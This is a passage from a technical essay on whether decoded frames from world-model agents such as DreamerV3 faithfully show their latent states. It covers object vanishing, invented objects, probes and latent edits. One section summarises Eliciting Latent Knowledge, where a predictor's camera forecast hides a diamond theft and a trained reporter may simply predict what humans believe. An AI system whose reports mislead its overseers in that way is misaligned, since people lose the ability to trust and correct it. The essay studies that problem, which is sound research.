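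The treatment group also reported greater satisfaction with the error reports, more trust and a lower mental workload, and all three differences were statistically significant. They averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 for the control group. That difference was not significant, so the extra pictures don't seem to have slowed people down much, if at all.

### What the experiment supports

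The study is stronger evidence than the test with four grandmasters because it had a control group and random assignment. It shows that these pictures helped people identify what had changed in these environments. Several features of the design make it hard to conclude much more.

Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents. Each one learned its task in a single fixed environment and never saw an object moved, blocked or removed, so it failed reliably when the researchers changed something. But this also meant that the agent had essentially one arrangement to expect, the one from training. Participants could have solved the task by spotting the difference between the generated picture and the snapshot, without learning anything about how the agent makes decisions.

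A saved screenshot of the original kitchen might therefore have worked just as well. The control group received no extra pictures, so the experiment can't rule this out. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens would be a harder test, because many scenes could lead it to take the same action, and the reverse model would have to pick one.

The pictures also show a counterfactual scene that would have come before an action the agent didn't take, rather than the agent's own rollout. In the study, the researchers chose both the action and the moment when the robot went wrong. A user at home would have to identify these first.

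The agent would not necessarily have taken the expected action in the scene shown. The reverse model infers which states tend to come before an action and its result, and its formula doesn't include the policy. Because the recordings came from the agent itself, it will often have chosen that action in these states, but its policy also changed during training. One could check by giving the inferred state to the final policy and looking at its action probabilities, but Singh and colleagues don't describe doing this.

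The experiment also doesn't show that model-based agents are easier to understand than model-free ones. Both groups watched the same DreamerV3 agents, and the researchers didn't test a model-free agent. The reverse model learns from recorded images and actions, which a model-free agent also produces, so researchers might be able to train a similar explainer for one.

Participants diagnosed past failures but did not predict what the agent would do next or rearrange the environment to make it succeed. Singh and colleagues suggest that the pictures could help people rearrange the environment, but say they didn't study this directly.

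### Helpful and faithful readouts

A readout is helpful if people do some task better with it than without it. Faithfulness depends on what the agent computed, so showing that a readout is helpful doesn't establish that it is faithful, or vice versa.

The saved screenshot of the kitchen could help participants by showing them exactly which object was missing, but it would not be faithful, because none of it came from the agent. The reverse is also possible, since even a faithful reading of KataGo's search tree would have misled anyone trying to predict the result.

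Trust is an even weaker sign of faithfulness. Higher trust is good only when the system is likely to be right. All the agents in the coffee experiment failed or took an inefficient route, yet the people who saw the pictures reported more trust. They may have been rating the explanations rather than the robot, since one of the survey's statements was "I am wary of the tool". Either way, their answers can't show whether the pictures matched what the agent had computed, because participants had no access to its latent states.

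## Why can a convincing frame omit the object that matters?

The training that makes the walls look right in a decoded frame gives very little weight to a key that covers four pixels. The frame can therefore omit the key, and the omission is easy to miss because it is natural to trust the whole frame when the walls, the floor and the door all look right.

### What a missing ball costs

A decoder learns by comparing its image with the real one. A common measure of the difference is the summed squared error:

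$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{12{,}288} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is one of the 64 × 64 × 3 colour values of the real image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat x_i$ is the decoder's value.

Suppose a ball covers 2 by 2 pixels and differs from the background by 0.8 in each of the three colour channels. The ball then accounts for 12 values, so drawing plain background in its place adds $12 \times 0.8^2 = 7.68$ to the error. If the decoder is also off by 0.05 on every background value, reducing this to 0.04 with more training would save $12{,}288 \times (0.05^2 - 0.04^2)$, or about 11. Few viewers would notice this improvement, because it is less than 3 of a screen's 256 brightness levels. But if the network can't both draw the ball and improve the background, it gets a lower error by improving the background.

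This calculation depends only on an object's size and contrast, so a ball that decides the game counts the same as a stain on the wall with the same size and contrast. If the ball's contrast were 0.2, omitting it would add only 0.48 to the loss.

By the same arithmetic, the ball should reappear once the background error is low enough. With a background error of 0.05 per value, the missing ball accounts for 20% of the total error. At 0.02, it accounts for 61%. The network can learn a simple, static background almost perfectly, so the ball eventually becomes the largest error left. If the background moves or is cluttered, its error may never get that low.

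When the decoder is trained jointly with the world model, all of this affects the agent as well as the decoded frames. Learning to predict reward can also lead the latent state to encode the key. But the agent in our room earns no reward until it delivers the key, so this training signal is almost absent until the agent has succeeded a few times.

### Faint objects and sharp guesses

A latent state may contain some information about the ball without fixing its position. A decoder that minimizes squared error then does best by drawing the average of the images that are still possible. On a black background, a pixel that the ball covers with probability $p$ should get a brightness of $0.8p$.

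If the ball is equally likely to be in any of $n$ places that don't overlap, the expected errors are:

| Possible places | Brightness of each faint ball | Error with faint balls | Error with one sharp guess | Error with no ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 7.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.84 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 5.76 | 11.52 | 7.68 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 7.68 |

With ten possible places, drawing ten faint balls is only slightly better than drawing none, and a viewer would probably overlook them. Drawing one sharp ball in a guessed place is much worse, because a wrong guess adds 7.68 to the error for the ball missing from its real position and another 7.68 for the ball in the wrong one.

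Some image generators learn to produce realistic images. A room with ten faint keys doesn't look real, so a decoder of this kind may draw one sharp key instead. If all ten positions are equally likely, the key will be in the wrong place nine times out of ten. The frame looks more convincing, but it omits the only hint that the key's position was uncertain.

Dreamer and Dreamer 4 sample each prediction before decoding it, so when a decoded frame shows the key sharply, its position can be part of the agent's own prediction. The problem arises when the latent state doesn't specify the position and the decoder supplies one.

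### Lost, undrawn and invented objects

An object can go wrong in a decoded frame in three ways, each of which misleads an observer differently.

| Failure | Correct in the latent state? | In the frame? | What an observer might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost object | No | No | The agent predicts that the object will be absent |
| Undrawn object | Yes | No | The agent has no information about the object |
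| Invented object | No | Yes | The agent has correctly located the object |

Suppose the key lies by the wall, but the decoded frame shows a bare floor. If the agent's internal state has lost the information about the key, the agent can't act on the key's position, and an observer who notices the omission is right to expect mistakes. But the decoder may have drawn what it usually draws when it has no information about the key, so the bare floor doesn't mean the agent has predicted an empty spot.

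A decoded frame can leave out a key that the agent's latent state still represents. An observer may then think the agent has missed the key, only to see it walk over and pick the key up. The Breakout ball missing from MuZero's decoded screens may be an example of this kind of omission. The frame would look the same if the latent state had lost the key, so telling the two cases apart requires tests on the latent state itself.

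An invented key is probably the most dangerous of the three for someone supervising the agent. The frame shows a key by the wall, perhaps because it lay there in most training images, but the latent state contains either no position for the key or a different one. Nothing in the frame looks wrong, so the supervisor has no reason to intervene.

### Vanishing objects in the first two Dreamers

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, called this problem "object vanishing". In images decoded by the first Dreamer in five simulated robot tasks, they found small or thin objects missing or in the wrong place. They attributed this to the effect calculated above: errors on small objects are insignificant next to errors on everything else, so the encoder receives too weak a signal to learn those objects.

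Their alternative, Dreaming, has no decoder. It uses contrastive learning, which trains the latent state to pick out the image that belongs to it from many others. These are some of the average scores over four training runs:

| Task | Dreamer | Dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher-hard (touch a small target with a two-part arm) | 8 | 868 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 264 | 752 |
| Connector-insert (plug in a millimetre-sized connector) | 169 | 629 |
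| Reacher-easy (same arm, larger target) | 947 | 905 |
| Cheetah-run | 781 | 566 |

The two Reacher tasks are the most informative comparison. Dreamer controlled the arm very well when the target was large and almost never succeeded when it was small. A small target also demands more precise movement, but Dreaming's score shows that an agent can do the task from the same camera images.

Removing the decoder was not enough by itself. A simpler version of Dreamer with a contrastive loss instead of a decoder scored only 115 on Reacher-hard. Dreaming also needed a separate linear prediction model and randomly cropped training images, scoring 232 without the model and 11 without the cropping.

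Cheetah-run shows the opposite problem. The camera follows the running robot, so the agent has to judge the robot's speed from the chequered floor moving past. Dreaming did worse here, and Okada and Taniguchi suggest that its contrastive loss could distinguish images by the robot's posture, with little use of the floor. To display Dreaming's predictions, they trained a separate decoder that could not change the latent states. The floor pattern was missing from the decoded frames. A training method that discards backgrounds can therefore lose a detail the agent needs.

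*Masked World Models for Visual Control* (Seo, Hafner and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem in DreamerV2. A robot arm had to reach a red block whose position changed in every trial. DreamerV2 succeeded less than 20% of the time, and its decoded predictions did not show the red block in the right place.

Their own agent, which succeeded more than 80% of the time, learns in two stages. First, an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) learns to reconstruct images from partly hidden features and to predict the reward. Then a world model learns to predict the autoencoder's features instead of pixels. Performance fell considerably when the team removed reward prediction, so better reconstruction alone did not solve the problem.

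The agent's scene contained blue and orange blocks that were irrelevant to the task. The autoencoder's reconstructions showed them, but frames decoded from the world model's predictions did not. An observer who looked only at the reconstructions would assume that the agent's predictions include both blocks, which they may not. Seo and colleagues conclude that the world model ignores the irrelevant blocks. That is plausible, but they judged it from decoded frames, where a block could be missing either because the prediction lost it or because the decoder didn't draw it.

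### Shrinking the objects on purpose

These results are several years old and concern earlier versions of Dreamer. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested whether small objects still cause problems by shrinking objects in five standard control tasks. They call the modified tasks DMC-Subtle.

| Task | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | Ball size and string width reduced to 1/12 |
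| Cartpole Swingup | Pole width reduced to 1/20 |
| Finger Turn | Target reduced to 1/2 |
| Point Mass | Moving point reduced to 1/6, goal marker removed |
| Reacher | Target reduced to 1/3 |

If "size" means diameter, the Reacher target has a ninth of its original area, and so a ninth of its original weight in the squared error.

Their agent, R2-Dreamer, is a DreamerV3 without a decoder. It compares the latent state with the encoder's output instead of comparing two images. A linear layer first converts the latent state into a vector of the same length as that output. The loss is

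$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between the $i$th number of the converted latent state and the $j$th number of the encoder's output. The first sum is small when each number in the latent vector rises and falls with its counterpart. The second, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.0005, discourages different numbers from repeating the same information.

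Morihira and colleagues expected this loss to preserve small objects because large backgrounds don't dominate it. Correlation also ignores scale, so a feature that tracks a tiny target can count as much as one that tracks the whole arm. But the encoder still has to produce such a feature.

The R2-Dreamer team trained every agent five times with different random seeds and evaluated each over ten episodes. The baselines were DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, two other decoder-free versions of Dreamer, and the model-free agent DrQ-v2. On 20 standard tasks, R2-Dreamer performed about as well as the baselines. It did substantially better on DMC-Subtle, though the team reports those scores only as learning curves.

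This result fits the idea that DreamerV3's latent states lose small objects, but does not establish it, because nobody examined the latent states directly. A low score could also mean that the latent state contained the target but the policy hadn't learned to use it, or that the latent state recorded the target's position too imprecisely.

To see what influenced the policy on Reacher, the team covered one part of the image at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the target, while the other policies responded to more diffuse areas. This suggests that the other policies used the target less, but their latent states may still have contained it. The test also used only the first image of each episode, in one of the five tasks.

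Pixel reconstruction can't be the only cause of the low scores either, because most of the baselines have no decoder. Several of them train on randomly shifted images, and R2-Dreamer's scores on DMC-Subtle fell when the team added such shifts. Training on these images teaches a network to ignore shifts of a few pixels, which is harmful when the target is only a few pixels wide. Yet Dreaming failed on Reacher-hard without its random crops, which also move objects within the image. So the effect of this kind of training on small objects seems to depend on the rest of the method.

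### Boxes in the wrong place

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about latent states. Its robot model, LeWAM, uses one network to predict both future latent states and the robot's next actions. It has no decoder and learned from human demonstrations.

The team added distracting objects to the scenes. In Lift, where a robot arm picks up an object, these were two grey boxes that wobbled without affecting anything and were larger than the objects the robot needed. After training LeWAM, the team froze it and trained a decoder on its latent states.

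The boxes were missing from some decoded frames and in the wrong place in others. The team then used linear probes, which are simple regressions fitted to predict positions and other facts about the scene from the latent state. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average.

| Model | Lift: task objects and robot | Lift: distracting boxes | Six tasks: task objects and robot | Six tasks: distractors |
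|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Dreamer | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Other reconstruction-based model | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The probes found almost no information about the boxes in LeWAM's latent state, yet the decoder sometimes drew them. Hegde and colleagues believe the decoder hallucinated them. A linear probe can miss information that a decoder, a more powerful network, could still use. But if the latent state contained the boxes' positions, the decoder should probably draw them in the right place.

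The earlier arithmetic could explain this even with a simple image generator. A large box that wobbles around one spot covers the middle of that spot most of the time, so the average of all its positions still looks like a box. In another task, one distractor was a dot that travelled along a curve. Its average would be a faint smear, and distractors were almost completely missing from the decoded predictions in that task. The team used a plain feed-forward decoder, which would fit this explanation if they trained it to minimize squared error.

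The invented boxes did no harm because the robot didn't need them. But a decoder could also draw a key that usually lies near the same spot by the wall, even if the latent state contained nothing about it.

The results for Dreamer in Lift are the clearest evidence here that a reconstruction loss can favour large objects over important ones. The probes recovered the irrelevant boxes much better than they recovered the robot and the object it had to lift. However, the team used its own version of Dreamer, trained on demonstrations, and in three of the six tasks the model's latent state contained almost nothing about the distractors.

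### Telling the decoder what to draw

One remedy is to remove the scenery from the images the decoder must reproduce. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) trained DreamerV3 with masks that pick out the task-relevant parts of each image. The encoder still receives the full image, but the decoder has to reproduce only those parts on a blank background. A blank background is easy to reproduce almost perfectly, so most of the remaining error comes from the objects that matter.

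The team tested this on tasks with driving videos playing in the background. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks. The version with exact masks from the simulator scored about as well as DreamerV3 did without the videos. When no simulator can supply masks, an image-segmentation model can produce them from one to ten marked examples. On a separate set of robot-arm tasks, the version using these masks had its clearest advantage over other methods when the objects were small.

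The method requires someone to know in advance what matters. In Cheetah Run, the masks included the robot but not the ground, and even with exact masks the agent did worse than DreamerV3 did without the videos. Kim and colleagues think the agent needed the ground to predict contact with it. The floor's importance in this task is evidently easy to underestimate, since Dreaming had lost the floor pattern it needed to estimate its speed.

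Masks can also be wrong and leave out the object they are meant to preserve. The segmentation model often missed parts of the robot's body, and the decoder learned to omit them too, which the team says made the latent states incomplete. They reduced the problem by training a second decoder to predict the mask, then ignoring the error at any pixel that this decoder marked as relevant and the segmentation model did not. This raised the Cheetah Run score from 486 to 619. But with only one marked example, the segmentation model had trouble finding the small objects in Reacher.

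The main problem for an observer is that an object's absence from the frame is no longer good evidence that it is absent from the latent state. If the mask covers only the agent, the key and the door, a vase on the floor will never appear in a decoded frame. The encoder still receives image data showing the vase, so the latent state may contain it. The frames reflect what the designers considered relevant, and an observer could mistake this for the agent's own selection.

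### Letting the agent choose where to look

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) has the agent learn its own mask. It divides the 64 by 64 image into an 8 by 8 grid, and a small network uses the previous latent state to set each cell's attention. Cells with low attention become dark before the image reaches the encoder. The decoder receives the attention map and has to reconstruct only the filtered image.

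In the best case, this reverses the earlier comparison, and omitting the ball changes the loss more than slightly improving the background does. A ball of 2 by 2 pixels takes up about a thousandth of the whole image but a sixteenth of one cell. If the agent attends only to the ball's cell, reducing the background error there from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the loss by about 0.16, while omitting the ball still adds 7.68.

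A penalty on total attention pushes the attention network to filter out as much of the image as possible, so training must also reward it for keeping something. Islam and Huber do this by training the model to infer the agent's last action from the change between two successive filtered images, which requires attending to whatever the action moved.

With changing photographs in the background, TaskSense averaged 490 points over six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Without them, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. On Walker Run, TaskSense scored 474 against DreamerV3's 724, although Islam and Huber say that it matches DreamerV3 on the standard tasks. They didn't test it on objects as small as those in DMC-Subtle.

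The frames are easier to interpret than frames with fixed masks. If a region is dark, very little information about it entered the latent state at that step, although the agent may remember it from earlier. An observer can also display the attention map.

The agent may attend to the wrong things because, as Islam and Huber acknowledge, the features that reveal its actions may not be the ones that determine its long-term reward. For example, the whole view changes when the agent turns, so the model can infer the action from the walls. A key on the floor adds nothing to that inference until the agent picks it up, so the attention network might darken the key's cell before the image reaches the encoder.

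### Doing without a decoder

A team can also remove the decoder from training, as in Dreaming and R2-Dreamer. The latent state then no longer has to hold enough information to reconstruct an image of the whole room. In the DMC-Subtle tests, removing the decoder was associated with better scores on small objects. R2-Dreamer also trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the R2-Dreamer team's own implementation of DreamerV3.

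Agents can still use imagined rollouts without a decoder. R2-Dreamer trains its policy on them, and TD-MPC2 plans with them. Islam and Huber therefore overstate the loss when they object that removing the decoder sacrifices the generative model needed for planning in imagination. Removing it does take away the observer's built-in display of what the agent imagines.

When an agent is trained without a decoder, one added afterward can partly fill the gap. Okada and Taniguchi added one to Dreaming, and it recovered the relevant positions and orientations in most of the tasks they showed. But as with any decoder that minimizes squared error, drawing a tiny target barely reduces the error, so the decoder may not learn to draw it even when the latent state contains its exact position. Small objects may therefore be missing from the decoded images even if the training method keeps the agent from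 losing them.

The observer can change the later decoder's loss. For example, errors on the pixels that the real key covers could count 100 times as much as other errors. Training would then strongly push the decoder to draw the key whenever the latent state contains its position.

The same weighting makes the decoder more likely to invent a key when the position is uncertain. If the weight is $w$ and the key covers a pixel with probability $p$, the best brightness for that pixel is no longer $0.8p$ but

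$$0.8 \times \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With ten equally likely places and a weight of 100, this gives a brightness of 0.73 instead of 0.08. The decoder would draw ten almost fully bright keys, and a viewer who noticed only one of them would usually be looking at the wrong place.

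## How can an observer test whether a frame matches the agent's latent state?

Comparing a predicted frame with what the camera later shows can reveal a mismatch but not its cause, a limit that also applies to Barker and Leonetti's test of translated plans. Suppose the decoded frame for ten steps ahead shows bare floor by the wall, but ten steps later the camera shows the key lying there. The world model may have failed to predict the key, or it may have predicted the key correctly and the decoder didn't draw it. If the environment involves chance, both may have worked properly, and the rollout may have sampled a future that did not occur.

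A match between a decoded frame and the camera image is weak evidence that the frame matches the latent state. If the key lies by the wall in 90% of rooms, a decoder that always draws it there has a 35% chance of matching the camera ten times in a row, even if the latent state contains no information about the key. The observer can guard against this by testing rooms where the key lies somewhere unusual.

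Frames can also match because most of a scene stays still. *Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a world model that predicts videos of a robot arm moving objects. On five difficult recordings, the version with the lowest pixel error showed about half as much movement as a version trained to restore motion. The researchers explain that a model can lower its pixel error by averaging over the possible futures, as with the faint balls described earlier, and that this average is almost static.

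### The same decoder for real and predicted states

An observer can tell prediction errors from decoder errors with a comparison that Guei and colleagues made by eye for MuZero. Once the real image arrives, the observer uses the same decoder to draw both the latent state encoded from that image and the state the agent had predicted for that moment. If only the picture from the predicted state is wrong, the prediction is the likely cause.

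Chen and colleagues put numbers on it, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures image accuracy in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher is better, and a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Their world model is a latent-flow model, which moves a latent state gradually from a starting image towards a goal. The decoder redrew real frames at about 27 dB, but frames from late in a 64-step rollout reached only 19 to 20 dB. The typical error rose from about 4.5% of the brightness range to 10 or 11%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the predicted latent states.

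A standard video predictor that received only the first and last images scored about 23 dB on the same recordings and reproduced the timing of the real motion. The future was therefore more predictable than the latent-flow model's results suggest, which makes it less likely that the model's predictions were reasonable futures that didn't happen.

The decoder may still be partly responsible for the error, because it learned from latent states of real frames and may decode predicted ones incorrectly. A possible check, proposed here, is to train a second decoder on predicted states, each paired with the real frame that followed. If this decoder draws the key in unusual positions where the original didn't, the rollout had kept the key.

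An average over the whole image is also a poor test of whether a small object is shown correctly. In the 64 by 64 frame from the earlier example, losing the ball would lower a score of 20 dB by only about 0.26 dB. In one of Chen and colleagues' rollouts, the object the robot was carrying vanished for over a dozen frames and then reappeared in the basket. A version that kept the object in view scored less than 0.6 dB higher on average.

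### Comparing latent states without a decoder

The observer can also skip the pictures and compare the latent states themselves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call their measure latent rollout consistency:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state predicted $H$ steps ahead, and $z_H$ is the one the encoder computes after the real images arrive. A score of 100% means perfect agreement, and 0% means the prediction is no better than predicting the average latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model "faithful" if it follows the environment accurately and retains its full state. This standard differs from the one for a faithful readout.

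They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a world model without a decoder, on three simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent must swing up a pole and balance it, the models that learned from images scored 64% (DreamerV3), 30% (TD-MPC2) and 97% (LeWM) after ten steps.

High consistency did not guarantee success. LeWM earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the exact physical state instead of images. TD-MPC2 succeeded without staying consistent over long rollouts. A version that received one image plus the true velocities had a consistency of 5% after 30 steps, but it earned 865, almost as much as the version with the exact state (878). TD-MPC2 may not need accurate long rollouts because its value estimate covers everything beyond its planning horizon.

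A low consistency score can come from encoder errors even when the predicted dynamics are correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by planning with a perfect simulator and corrupting only the encoder. Small encoder errors grew over the rollout and consistency collapsed, though the reward could remain high. Their main tests also replayed random actions, so the scores may have penalized errors in situations that the trained agents avoid.

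For our purposes, the measure has the same weakness as pixel error. It gives more weight to the numbers in the latent state that vary most. If the key affects only a few numbers that vary little, the agent could lose track of the key with almost no effect on the score. A latent state that hardly changes would also be easy to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combine the measure with tests of what the latent state contains.

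### Training a stronger decoder

If the key is missing even when the decoder reconstructs a real frame from its latent state, the latent state may lack the key or the decoder may be too weak. An observer can test whether the decoder is too weak by freezing the latent states and training a more powerful decoder on them.

In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for LeWM and a similar model, SMWM, on images of a robot arm placing a mug on a plate. Decoders with 12 layers gave poor pictures. Decoders with 24 layers got the overall layout right but still blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects. Li and colleagues conclude that fine details are "less accessible" in these latent states.

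That wording is appropriately cautious because both decoders minimized squared pixel error, which gives small objects little weight at any depth. Both also trained for a fixed 100 epochs, or passes through the data. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) show the same image at several stages of a decoder's training on frozen latent states, and it becomes steadily more accurate. An observer who stopped training early would mistake the decoder's errors for errors in the latent state.

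Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that LeWM's latent states contained more than the blurred pictures showed. For each of 50 scenes, the world model predicted the outcomes of 50 action sequences, and the system executed the one whose predicted final latent state was closest to the goal's. The researchers then repeated the ranking with latent states encoded from the real final images.

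| World model | Success with predicted outcomes | Success with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' model (NFWM) | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| LeWM | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| SMWM | 32.7% | 50.0% |

Random choice succeeds 26% of the time. LeWM clearly beat this using its encoded states but not its predicted states, so much of its difficulty came from the predictions. NFWM failed in almost half the scenes even with real outcomes. Those failures arose because distance to the goal was an imperfect measure of success, so better predictions couldn't have fixed them.

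NFWM avoids the problem of a weak decoder. Its encoder is an invertible function, so running it backwards turns any latent state into exactly one image. If the key is missing from that image, it is missing from the latent state. However, the latent state must be as large as the image, and planning took about 35 times as long as with the compact LeWM. Li and colleagues also remove noise from the images before displaying them, so an observer would want to see the originals too.

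Even an exact image doesn't show what the agent uses. Li and colleagues tested an agent that pushes a block to a target. When they removed the part of its training that makes distances between latent states reflect the effects of actions, the encoder was still invertible, so it lost no information, but the success rate fell from 86% to 34%. They trained each version once.

### Locating the key with a classifier

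An observer can test for the key alone instead of judging the whole image. In our room, the observer would divide the floor into an 8 by 8 grid and train a small classifier to identify which cell holds the key from the latent state. The simulator supplies the correct answers, and the agent's networks stay frozen. The observer then applies the classifier to new rooms, first to latent states of real frames and then to predicted latent states.

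The classifier has to do better than always naming the most common cell. Another control is to shuffle the correct answers and retrain, which should destroy any real relationship between the latent states and the answers. Hegde and colleagues did this when they searched latent states for information about distracting boxes, and the shuffled versions scored zero or below for every model.

The classifier's design also matters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the physical state of a simulated CartPole with a reversible function, which preserved all the information. A linear readout then performed poorly, while a nonlinear one remained perfect. In another experiment, they added noise to the predicted motion. Readouts from encoded states stayed perfect while the agent's reward fell, so a classifier's success on real frames is not evidence about the rollout.

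Li and colleagues tested whether a world model's latent state shows that a collision is imminent, both when the state comes from a real frame and when it is imagined. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly between pipes, they trained a small network to estimate the probability of dying at the next step. Just before one collision, the estimate from the real frame was at least 99% for NFWM and two simpler world models. After six imagined steps leading to the same collision, it was 97% for NFWM but only 7% and 5% for the others. This is a single example, and the network learned from real frames, so the other models' imagined states might still have encoded the danger in a form the network hadn't learned to recognize.

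Classifiers can also test for facts that a still frame can't show. For example, a frame of a ball looks the same whether the ball is moving up or down. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that latent states usually gave positions accurately but velocities less so, especially when the models learned from images. A decoded frame can therefore show the ball in the right place even when the latent state encodes the wrong direction.

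### Moving the key inside the latent state

Finding the key's position in the latent state doesn't show that the agent uses it. A causal test changes the position and looks for effects:

1. Show the agent pairs of rooms that differ only in the key's position, and average the difference between their latent states.
2. Add this difference to the latent state in a new room. The camera image stays the same.
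3. Decode the edited state, and compare the value and the action probabilities before and after the edit.
4. Roll the world model forward with actions that would pick up the key at its new position and carry it to the door. See whether the predicted reward rises at the delivery.
5. Repeat with a random edit of the same size.

The fourth step is necessary because the predicted reward is 0 until the delivery, wherever the key is. The value may also barely change: with DreamerV3's discount factor, moving the key so that delivery takes 30 steps instead of 20 lowers the value from 0.94 to 0.91. Removing the only key should push the value towards 0, which is much easier to detect. The observer also has to read the effects immediately or within an imagined rollout, because the encoder will soon receive observations of the real key again.

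Researchers have tried parts of this. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a simulation of two moving discs. Editing the world model's 192-number state changes a disc's velocity, and the model then continues without new observations. The follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (2026), reports that four adjustable numbers were enough for such an edit, though the method had to be fitted to one particular trained model. The model received numbers instead of images, and no agent chose actions.

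Edits have been less successful in DreamerV3. *RolloutFaith* (2026) compares eleven ways of editing its latent state in Crafter. Eight steps after the edits, the measured gains were all close to zero, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The methods may have missed the right part of the latent state, or the world model may have undone the changes. However, researchers have used such edits to redirect a model-free agent in the puzzle game Sokoban.

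For the agent in our room, the possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | Has anyone run this kind of test on a world model? |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder draws the key from the real frame's latent state but not from the predicted one | The rollout lost the key or changed its form | Yes |
| Only a deeper decoder draws the key | The latent state contains the key, and the first decoder was too weak | Yes |
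| The frame omits the key, but the classifier locates it | The decoder left out an object that the latent state contains | Yes |
| The frame shows the key, but the classifier only guesses | The decoder probably invented the key's position | Yes, with distracting boxes |
| After the edit, the frame, reward, value and action all fit the new position | The frame shows information that the agent uses | Proposal |
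| The action and value change, but the frame doesn't | The agent uses a position that the decoder doesn't draw | Proposal |
| The frame changes, but the action and value don't | The agent doesn't use the displayed position, at least in this situation | Proposal |
| The action fits the new position, but the predicted reward doesn't | The policy and the world model disagree about the key | Proposal |
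| Nothing changes | The edit failed, or the latent state doesn't contain the position | Partly, in Crafter |

### A perfect frame of a misleading scene

A frame could pass all these tests and still mislead, because a camera doesn't record everything that happens. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a proposed series of actions, and people approve the actions if the forecast shows the diamond in place.

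Suppose the actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts an image of a diamond. Its latent state may also represent the theft, perhaps because that helps it predict what the camera would show if the picture fell over. Even then, a perfect decoder would draw the diamond, since it reproduces what the camera will show, and the frame would leave out the theft.

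In our room, someone might replace the key with a copy that looks identical but doesn't open the door. If the agent's latent state represents the swap, its value should fall towards 0 while the frame still shows a key. An observer who prints the value beside the frame would notice the mismatch. But if the agent earned its reward for what the camera showed, the value would stay high even if the latent state represented the swap.

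Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider training a reporter, a network that takes the predictor's latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" answers from what the latent state represents about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases.

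They examine several remedies and describe how each could fail:

| Remedy | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give people more sensors and AI assistance when they label cases | They would detect more thefts | The reporter could learn to predict what these better-informed people would believe, and some thefts could fool them too |
| Penalize complex reporters | Reading out a fact may be simpler than simulating a person | The predictor may represent the world in such unfamiliar terms that translation is more complex |
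| Penalize reporters that need a lot of computation | Reading out a fact may be quicker | Translation could be slow, and the simulation could take shortcuts |
| Check whether answers to related questions agree | Human mistakes may lead to contradictions | A reporter could give a consistent but false account |

These failures are hypothetical. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible case in which a method would fail, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. A real reporter might be a direct translator without any special measures.

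What a readout learns depends heavily on where its labels come from. Hegde and colleagues and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took true positions from a simulator, so training did not favor readouts that predicted what a person would believe instead. Researchers could also take true labels from a simulated vault, train a reporter only on thefts that the camera shows, and test it on hidden ones. Good results would be encouraging but would cover only the kinds of theft the researchers thought to simulate.

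## Is a model-free policy harder to read?

A model-free agent has no predicted state that an observer could decode, compare or edit. An observer who wants to know what the agent expects to happen has to look elsewhere, and for some agents the trained values provably don't contain that information.

### What a value leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, studied agents that learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$ and take the action with the highest value. They use "intended outcome" to mean the future states that an agent expects to follow from an action and that make it prefer that action to another.

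Their proof uses a tiny environment in which the agent first goes up or down. Either way, its next action earns a reward of 2 or 1. The starting state therefore has a value of 2, and we can't tell from this value whether the agent expects to go up or down. We would have the same problem in our room if two keys lay at equal distances on opposite sides. Yau and colleagues conclude that no method can reliably recover the intended outcome from trained values when several policies are equally good.

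The proof applies only to the values themselves. A neural network computes those values from many internal activations, which may contain information about the future that the values omit.

### Recording expectations during training

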